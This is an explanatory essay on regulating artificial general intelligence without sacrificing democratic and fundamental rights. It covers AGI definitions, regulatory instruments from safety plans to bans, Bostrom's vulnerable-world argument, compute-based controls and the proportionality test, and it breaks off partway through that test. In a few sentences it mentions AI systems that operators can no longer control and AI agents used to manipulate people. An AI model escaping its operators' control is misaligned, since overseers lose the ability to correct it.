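# Whether artificial general intelligence can be regulated in a way that preserves democratic and fundamental rights

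## What regulating AGI involves, and what democracy and rights require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Regulators' concerns include biological attacks and cyberattacks planned with a model's help, systems that their operators can no longer control, and governments or firms using AGI to make themselves impossible to remove from power.

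Preventing such harms may require inspections of private data centres, secrecy about what the inspectors find, permits for research and a strong central authority. Each of these can damage liberty and self-government. Doing little can also damage them, because it leaves decisions that affect everybody to the managers of a few companies, and a person whom an AI system spies on or injures loses privacy or safety whether or not the state was involved.

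### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and it has since become shorthand for various kinds of very capable AI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions, then proposes a grid of performance and generality instead of a single threshold. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system performs that well.

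| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | a calculator | human workers hired online for small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
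| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling in a few fields does not raise it. Morris and colleagues regard "Competent AGI" as the nearest match for most earlier definitions. OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a threshold that Morris and colleagues place at the Virtuoso level. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) focuses on Expert AGI. A statute that covered "AGI" without defining it could therefore apply from the median, the 90th percentile or the 99th, depending on which definition a court accepted.

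Morris and colleagues made two choices that matter to anyone drafting such a statute. They rate a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a model that has never left a company's own computers can count as AGI. They also grade autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person directing it, on a separate scale. A very capable model may still work only as a tool, and people still decide how much autonomy to give it.

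Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks count in the grid or what share of them a system must pass, and they call the share an open research question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the grid treats generality as all-or-nothing, and describes their alternative of five degrees. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more serious problem for lawmakers, which is that the choice of tests and any later revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. A legislature that copied the grid into law would let a regulated company control the standard it is measured against.

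*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a single well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though these figures are now dated, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding the scores can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%, though a person who couldn't retain what they learned from one day to the next could hold few jobs.

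The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not the other. Competent AGI must translate as well as a typical translator, program as well as a typical programmer, and match typical practitioners in most other skills, a range no single person can cover. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly choose not to measure AI against that kind of aggregate. A model with the all-round ability of one educated person, but no professional's skill, would meet their definition of AGI but fall short of the standard set by Morris and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who include Morris and Legg, have shifted the comparison by proposing to test systems against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

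In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI after the release of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

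As of December 2026, the strongest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). They do worse on work that calls for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Hong (2026) tried six models on the daily tasks of the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for employees. Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which seems about right.

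Legislators have mostly avoided the argument by counting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations. A count is easier to verify than a percentile of human skill, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. But compute is an imprecise measure of capability, and two models on the same side of a legal threshold can differ greatly in what they can do. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis of improvements that developers add after training, such as access to tools or better prompting. Most of these improvements helped a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five, and they often required less than 1% of the original compute.

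### The instruments, mildest first

Governments have roughly seven kinds of rule to choose from. In order of how much freedom each takes from a developer, they are:

1. Published safety plans: a developer must make public how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.
2. Incident reports: a developer must tell an authority, within a fixed time, when something has gone badly wrong, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that let whoever has them run the model).
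3. Independent audits: a developer must open its records to an outside examiner, who checks whether the firm does what it has promised.
4. Pre-release testing: a developer must give a government body or an outside evaluator access to a model before customers get it.
5. Licensing: anyone who wants to train or release a model of a certain kind must first get an authority's permission.
6. Limits on chips and computing: chipmakers, exporters and data-centre operators must refuse, cap or report the supply of computing power to certain customers or for certain uses.
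7. Pauses and bans: everyone within reach of the law must stop a class of AI development, for a time or for good.

Licensing is a large step beyond duties to publish, report, submit to audit or allow tests. A developer that has met those duties may go ahead, and an authority that wants to stop it needs some further power and a reason for using it. Under licensing, the developer must wait for approval, so an official who is slow, overworked or hostile can block a model by doing nothing. Defenders of licensing reply that the wait is intended, because some mistakes cannot be left to a later lawsuit. For example, once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, no later order can recall the copies.

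Limits on computing power extend regulation to firms that may never have trained a model. To apply these limits, a data-centre operator has to know something about who its customers are and what they are running. A ban requires the same information about everyone, including those who do not want to provide it.

Pre-release testing already happens by agreement. For example, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, without payment, using the company's API and some information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This arrangement may be honest, but the developer decides how much the tester sees and could refuse outside testing altogether. A statute could require the testing and set how much access the tester gets.

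The order of the list is only a rough guide to how much each measure affects rights. An audit in which examiners read users' conversations would intrude on privacy far more than a licence based on test scores. A short pause that covers three companies may burden fewer people than permanently requiring every cloud provider to identify its customers.

### Three meanings of "democratic"

People who call for democratic control of AGI can mean different things. Some may mean that the people who make the rules answer to voters. A parliament that passes a licensing act meets this standard, and an agency of unelected experts meets it indirectly if parliament set its task and can take that task away. Others may mean that citizens help shape the rules, for example through public comments or a randomly chosen citizens' assembly. Still others may mean that people subject to a decision can challenge it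 in court, expose it in the press and vote out the officials responsible.

Any of these can exist without the others. An elected legislature could validly vote to let a security agency shut down laboratories by secret order, with no appeal. An AI company could consult a hundred thousand people about how its model should behave without being accountable to any of them. Lazar and Pascal (2024) write in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." They argue that whoever invites the inputs has already set the agenda and decided where advice is welcome. Governments also set agendas, but voters can dismiss a government, and a chatbot's users have no such power over the board of the company that makes it.

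These meanings of democracy can also conflict. When a court strikes down a popular AI law because it violates free expression, it protects people's ability to contest power but also overrules their elected representatives. Some supporters of democracy see this as a defect of constitutional courts, while others see it as the reason to have them. Saying that AGI rules should be "democratic" does not settle this disagreement.

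### What rights forbid and what they may demand

Fundamental rights, such as free expression, privacy, due process and equal treatment, bind the state. A company that closes someone's account does not ordinarily violate that person's constitutional freedom of speech, but a ministry that orders the closure may well violate it.

Most of these rights are qualified, which means the state may limit them for a legitimate aim if the limit passes certain tests, above all proportionality. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, to which 46 states belong, the rights to private life, expression, assembly and association are all qualified. A few rights are absolute. The Convention's prohibition of torture has no exceptions, and governments may not suspend it even in a war or national emergency, when they may suspend other rights. American constitutional law has no such formal division. The First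 Amendment is worded as an absolute, but courts uphold some limits on speech and require more justification for some kinds of limit than for others.

Training a model, publishing its weights and keeping one's computing private are protected, if at all, by qualified rights. A licensing law that limits one of these rights may therefore still be lawful if the state can justify the limit. No justification is enough to limit an absolute right. The police could not torture a suspect to find stolen weights they believed he had hidden, even if they also believed that the weights' release would kill thousands. Freedom of thought is partly absolute and partly qualified. A state may never punish an engineer for believing that she ought to publish a training method, though it may sometimes stop her from publishing it.

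Rights can also oblige the state to act. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the homes below it. The authorities had known of the danger and done too little, and in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The court reasoned that states must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, with rules that cover licensing, operation and supervision. That reasoning could reasonably extend to AI laboratories, but it applies only to a danger that the authorities know of or ought to know of, and much of the dispute about AGI is over whether there is such a danger.

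The United States Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). A father had beaten his young son, causing permanent brain damage, after county social workers received repeated reports of abuse. The court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the state may do and does not generally oblige it to protect people from one another. So Congress may protect Americans from a company's AI but generally has no constitutional duty to do so, whereas a European government may violate people's rights if it fails to protect them from a known and deadly risk.

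European institutions have applied this kind of thinking to AI for some years. In a 2020 study, a committee of the Council of Europe, the body behind the Convention, concluded that existing law did not adequately safeguard human rights, democracy and the rule of law in relation to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a guide to that study, lists facial recognition and predictive policing among the threats from the state, and profiling and manipulation among those from large technology companies. A government's duty to protect people's rights does not cancel its duty to refrain from violating them, so a government that searches private servers to keep the public safe must still justify the search to the servers' owners.

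### Four separable questions

Whether a democracy can regulate AGI and preserve fundamental rights depends on whether the state may restrict AGI, who may decide to restrict it, how the state must use that power, and whether the power can stay limited.

Suppose a law forbids training a model above some threshold without a licence. Whether the state may do this at all depends on how grave and how likely the danger is, how much the law restricts liberty, and whether a milder measure would be enough. The facts about AI matter most to this question. Someone who thinks today's models are far from dangerous can reasonably reject a licence requirement that someone impressed by their progress accepts, even if both hold the same view of rights.

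Who has the authority to decide depends much less on forecasts. A president might impose the licence by decree, a legislature might enact it, or the leading companies might agree on something similar among themselves. A restriction can be justified in substance and still come from people with no authority to impose it. The same is true of a decision to build AGI, and Lazar and Pascal object that a few people at a few companies are making that decision on everyone's behalf.

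Even if a legislature had good reason to enact the licensing requirement, the agency could still apply unpublished criteria, refuse a firm because its owner had criticised the government, or give no reasons for its decisions. These are faults in how officials use their power, and a court can correct them while leaving the law itself in place.

Whether the power can stay limited is the hardest of the four questions to answer in advance, because it depends on what officials will do with inspectors, data and precedents once they have them. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush them and a state too weak to govern. They argue that AGI could push a country out on either side, by giving the state unprecedented means of surveillance or by giving private groups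 abilities that no government can match. A licensing agency with an expiry date and a small budget would be of little use to a despot, but it may also be too weak to regulate a company with AGI.

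## The argument that preventing AI catastrophe requires giving up liberty

A government able to stop everyone from misusing AGI might be too powerful for a free country. Some supporters of surveillance and some opponents of regulation both rely on a version of this argument, which has four premises:

1. AGI could let small groups cause mass harm.
2. Defences will not suffice, so governments must keep most people from getting access to dangerous AI.
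3. Preventing access takes pervasive monitoring and a strong central power.
4. Such power is incompatible with a free society, or will not stay limited.

If all four premises are true, a country cannot keep its liberty and also be safe from AI. People who fear catastrophe more than despotism may then conclude that liberty must be given up, while those who fear despotism more may conclude that governments should leave AI alone and accept the danger. Neither conclusion follows if any of the premises is false. For example, if watching a few dozen companies were enough to prevent catastrophe, nobody would have to choose between liberty and safety.

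### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind the first three premises. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

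Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicists who discovered fission did not know in advance that bombs would require such materials.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

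- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everybody opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

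He then rejects the milder options as general solutions. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die. Improving people's motives helps surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of them is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive. He concludes that only much stronger preventive policing and global governance would protect against most black balls.

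Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can dispatch a drone or a police unit. He calculates that tags for the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. If a single attack could kill billions, every state would have to take part in such a scheme, and he compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He thinks waiting for proof is risky, since a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning.

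But he has large reservations about all this. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He admits that his proposals could help despots survive rebellions, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, or produce a world government that never permits an alternative to itself. Even a system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", so he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it operates. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

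Bostrom wants states to be able to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but a camera that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect a political meeting. He treats the race to build superintelligence as a different kind of vulnerability from nuclear bombs that are easy to build. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Putting a camera on every citizen would not address that race, because it is between a few companies and governments. A reader could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and still think that AGI calls for treaties between states more than for surveillance of the public.

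### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that each person or group with access to a dangerous AI system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. With N such actors, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. Defences that stop 99% of attempts reduce each actor's chance to one in a hundred million.

| Actors with access | Share of attempts that defences stop | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over 50 years |
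|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

The jump from 0.1% to 63% shows the importance of premise 1, that AGI would put mass harm within the reach of many people. The fall from 63% to 1% bears on premise 2, that defences will not suffice. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the disaster. A society might tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a long power cut, but it could hardly accept the same yearly chance of losing a billion people, which adds up to a 39% chance over fifty years.

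Cutting the number of actors from a million to a thousand reduces the yearly risk more than the 99% defence does, to 0.1% instead of 1%. Premise 3 is about what it would take to make and maintain that cut. A few hundred inspectors could perhaps watch a thousand laboratories, but if the other 999,000 actors already had the software at home, the police would have to find them. The figures in the table don't bear on premise 4, because we can't infer from the chance of an attack how officials will use the power to prevent one.

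In some ways, these assumptions understate the risk. Some attackers, including many hackers, can easily retry. If they make a hundred independent attempts against a defence that stops 99% of them, they have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Actors also copy one another, and Bostrom expects a first attack to inspire more. Having few actors does not guarantee safety either. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning people judge the same risky act separately and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. If ten laboratories each had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model was safe to publish, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would publish it.

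The rarity of plotters also limits what surveillance can achieve. Bostrom supposes that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But if one person in a million is a plotter, a monitoring system that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand will flag about a thousand innocent people for every plotter in the population.

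### Whether AGI would arm small groups

Nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is accurate, and some writers think existential risk gets too much attention. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, grants that it deserves some attention but argues that fixating on it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as errors in military targeting. He may be right about public priorities, but existing harms are not evidence that larger ones are impossible.

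The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees, arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He points to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A hacker needs little beyond a computer. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a group without state backing could plausibly build an autonomous AI cyberweapon one day. But most cyberattacks do far less damage than Bostrom's threshold. An engineered pandemic could pass that threshold, but the attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Premise 1 is therefore easier to believe about serious harm than about the end of civilisation, which is what the case for extreme measures depends on.

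### Resilience or nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of the idea that governments must keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its economic effects will take decades. They argue that the main approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, the capacity to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means preventing the spread of dangerous AI, as treaties are meant to do for nuclear weapons.

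Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand. An executive order banning a model's release because criminals might misuse it would have all three.

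Their case against nonproliferation is mostly practical. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, while the core techniques for building AI are public and rivals can match the best models within months. If controls delay the spread of AI by only a few months, governments should spend that time preparing. To delay it longer, they will have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. A technical breakthrough that made training cheap could still make the controls ineffective, and a society that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

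Their main evidence is from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

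Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to be smooth, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. If the government does not improve, they expect it to end up taking the extraordinary measures anyway.

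This last admission is the weakest point in their position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that findings favourable to cyber defence assume that companies will invest in it. An attacker who spends anything has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A hospital that cannot afford to replace its old computers gains little from excellent defensive software.

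Biological attacks may be even harder to defend against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Developers can patch a browser in days, but nobody can immunize a population that quickly. So the record of fuzzers, though good evidence about software, is weak evidence about pathogens.

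Resilience also requires monitoring. To screen DNA orders, a supplier must know who its customers are and what they are making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems which analyse large streams of data for a government could also serve surveillance and social control. This monitoring differs from Bostrom's Panopticon in how many people the state watches and for what. Bostrom recommends monitoring DNA suppliers as a partial measure, so he and his critics disagree less about the next few steps than their conclusions suggest.

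A mixed policy seems better than either alternative. *Military AI Cyber Agents* recommends combining nonproliferation with faster investment in defensive AI and tougher infrastructure, partly because states can hide cyberweapons so easily that a ban would not be enough. In the arithmetic above, a 99% defence or a thousandfold cut in the number of actors would, on its own, leave a fifty-year risk that many people would find too high. Together they reduce that risk to 0.05%.

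### How many actors need watching

The argument's third premise, that prevention requires pervasive monitoring, looks weaker because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government could monitor. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that no AI input is as controllable as uranium, but that computing power comes closest because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips.

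Several proposals rely on this bottleneck. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's recommendation, which it calls Plan A, would slow research, force laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Critics called the plan's chip rules a global panopticon.

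The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote an earlier scenario with the group, answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts about their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which inconvenience factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients but have not produced a police state.

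He also explains why the rules do not need to cover private computers. One specialised chip, the H100, costs about $40,000, and linking ordinary devices together is very inefficient. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, the plan would cap it or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI.

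Other writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, which would leave most programmers and customers alone. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues against most AI regulation, but it rates limits on hardware as the least intrusive on individual rights. It objects much more to controls on software and publication because they would involve close surveillance of engineers and researchers.

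Some proposals would restrict research as well as hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would track chips and cap training compute, but it would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A research ban applies even to people working at a whiteboard, which makes it much closer to the closure of physics departments that Bostrom imagined than to the inspection of a chip factory.

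The treaty goes so far because the number of companies able to train a given model grows over time. Alexander reports that the price of a unit of computing falls by about 30% a year. Bullock and colleagues report that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance has halved roughly every eight months since 2012. If both trends continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $375,000 in four years. A register of chips might still cover everyone who could afford that, but inspectors would have to examine thousands of customers instead of a few dozen.

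Open-weight models shorten the delay further because their users do not have to train anything. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) measures the gap in cybersecurity as of October. Plan A would therefore ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but adds that no one would search private computers for old copies. The ban would not affect models with dangerous abilities that people had already downloaded.

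A government can now regulate the training of the most capable models by watching relatively few companies. It could not control a model already on a million laptops without watching a great many people. Supporters of early regulation therefore have a good argument based on liberty, because intervening while a capability is still in a few data centres may avoid a much more intrusive search later. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the capability will spread anyway. Each side could be right about some capabilities, depending on how long defenders need and how long the controls last.

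Alexander's comparison with Xanax addresses the monitoring in premise 3 but does much less to address the worry about central power. Plan A's chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China stop them from running at any time, whereas no drug regulator can shut every pharmacy in the world. A system may monitor very few people and still give two governments enormous power over everyone who depends on AI.

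### Howard's warning about licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, centred his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) on this worry about power. He was responding to Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who had proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licensing for frontier models.

Howard argues that no developer can guarantee that people will never use a general-purpose model for harm, because such a model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any end. A regulator that insists on this guarantee must therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow only restricted products. The developer's staff, officials who can compel the developer, and anyone who steals the model will still have full access. If AI is as powerful as advocates of licensing believe, these few people will gain a huge advantage over everyone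 else, and people who most want power will seek that position. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and keep the technology open, so that many people can study it and build defences.

The argument is strongest against someone who thinks AGI will be extremely powerful, because the more dangerous a model is in the hands of the public, the more dangerous it is when only a ministry or a company has it. Bostrom has a similar worry about a world government that can never be replaced.

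One reply is that power is becoming concentrated without any licences. Alexander expects that the present race, if it does not end in disaster, will by default leave one company far ahead, and that this company and its government will then share the gains or fight over them. Companies can also restrict access without a licensing law. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version with strong safeguards for the public and another for which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply. The gap Howard describes between the full model and the public product already exists, and if a government did nothing, a company would decide who gets the full model.

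Another reply is that rules can spread power as well as concentrate it. Plan A would make companies publish their research methods, so that anyone with as much compute could build a comparable model, and would put the same ceiling on everybody. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a numerical limit on computing is fairer than licensing because it applies equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency can favour established firms over new ones.

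Alexander is less hopeful than the planners and warns that a government might enact the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish methods, which spreads it. This is a serious objection to any such package, because a legislature can pass only part of it. Drafters could reduce the danger by making the restrictions lapse if the duties to share lapse, although a later legislature could repeal that clause too.

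Howard's preferred policy of punishing harmful uses works when the offender survives, the police can find him and the damage can be repaired. An attack that killed millions might not meet any of these conditions. His argument is therefore stronger for keeping most models open than for keeping open a model that could help its user start a pandemic.

History offers some evidence on whether restrictions stay limited, and Kapoor and Narayanan give cases on both sides. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online, but the version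 that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. By contrast, terrorism with dynamite helped create a lasting federal surveillance apparatus.

These cases refute the claim that such power never stays limited, but they give little reason to expect the same with AGI. Encryption was useful to banks and shops, so they had good reason to oppose the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each new dual-use technology to bring demands for further restrictions, and they ask advocates of strong measures to say in advance where they would stop. This is a fair request, since someone who supports inspections of chip factories should be able to say whether she would also support a permit for every model, or restrictions on where researchers may travel.

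### The narrow corridor

A state can threaten liberty by being too weak as well as too powerful, but the four premises include only the second threat. Bullock and colleagues take from Acemoglu and Robinson the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan", which cannot keep order or protect rights. Liberty survives in the corridor only while the state and society grow stronger together, each pushing back against the other.

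Technology can shift this balance in either direction. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work, by bringing many people together, made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. That gave ordinary people power over elites, and democratic states adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining. AGI could strengthen the state by making society more "legible", the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how easily officials can see and measure it. A government that could analyse huge amounts of data in real time might predict what individuals will do.

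The opposite danger is that private groups with AGI could use many AI agents to coordinate faster than any ministry, or to manipulate people into a scheme they do not understand. If the police and courts cannot stop such groups, formal rights will do little for their victims. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify carefully considered limits on who can use these abilities. They also discuss automated administration and AI-assisted coups, which could push a country towards despotism from inside the government.

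The framework gives reason to doubt that premise 4 always holds. A stronger regulator need not destroy liberty if courts, the press, opposition parties and citizens become stronger as well. But the framework does not support leaving AI unregulated to avoid despotism, because a government that cannot restrain a company or a terrorist group with AGI has also left the corridor.

The corridor framework is less useful for judging a particular law. It offers no way to measure where a country sits in the corridor, and Bullock and colleagues note that the right balance differs with a country's history, culture and economy. Two people can accept the framework and still disagree about whether a licensing agency would move their country closer to one edge or the other. The framework does suggest that when such an agency is designed, each new power for the state should come with a new power for someone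 outside it, such as a right of appeal, a publication duty or an independent inspector.

### Progress, safety and participation

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into AI, describes the choice in terms of three goals. In its founding white paper (2023), it calls the apparent conflict between progress, safety and participation the "transformative technology trilemma", and it names three ways of failing:

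- Capitalist acceleration sacrifices safety for the sake of progress, while keeping some basic participation.
- Authoritarian technocracy sacrifices participation for the sake of safety, while keeping some basic progress.
- Shared stagnation sacrifices progress for the sake of participation, while also keeping some basic safety.

The organisation blames existing institutions for the trilemma and does not consider it inevitable. It proposes research into better ways to find out what people value and to make decisions together. Whether new institutions could do this quickly enough for AGI is uncertain, and the white paper is more a programme of work than a demonstration that they could.

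The debate usually sets safety against liberty, and the trilemma adds progress as a third consideration. Bostrom presents his Panopticon as a way to make continued invention safe, but it would require constant surveillance and would be a form of authoritarian technocracy. Plan A gives up a decade of progress towards superintelligence to gain safety and time for public debate, which its opponents would call stagnation. Kapoor and Narayanan hope to avoid the trade-off by spending on defences, but their plan needs a government better at ordinary policymaking than the American one has been lately.

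Even without surveillance, people can lose their say over AGI if a few executives or officials decide how fast to build it and who may use it.

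## Proportionality: when a limit on rights is justified

A government that prevented catastrophe by inspecting only a few dozen companies would still limit people's rights. The companies have property and trade secrets, their engineers have the freedom to do research, and their customers could lose a tool they rely on. Courts in Europe and many other places use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may impose such limits.

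### The five steps

Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out the test for the European Union's institutions, and for its member states when they apply EU law. A court that follows it goes through five steps:

1. Legal basis: a law must authorise the limit and must be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
2. Legitimate aim: the limit must serve a public interest that the Union recognises, or protect other people's rights.
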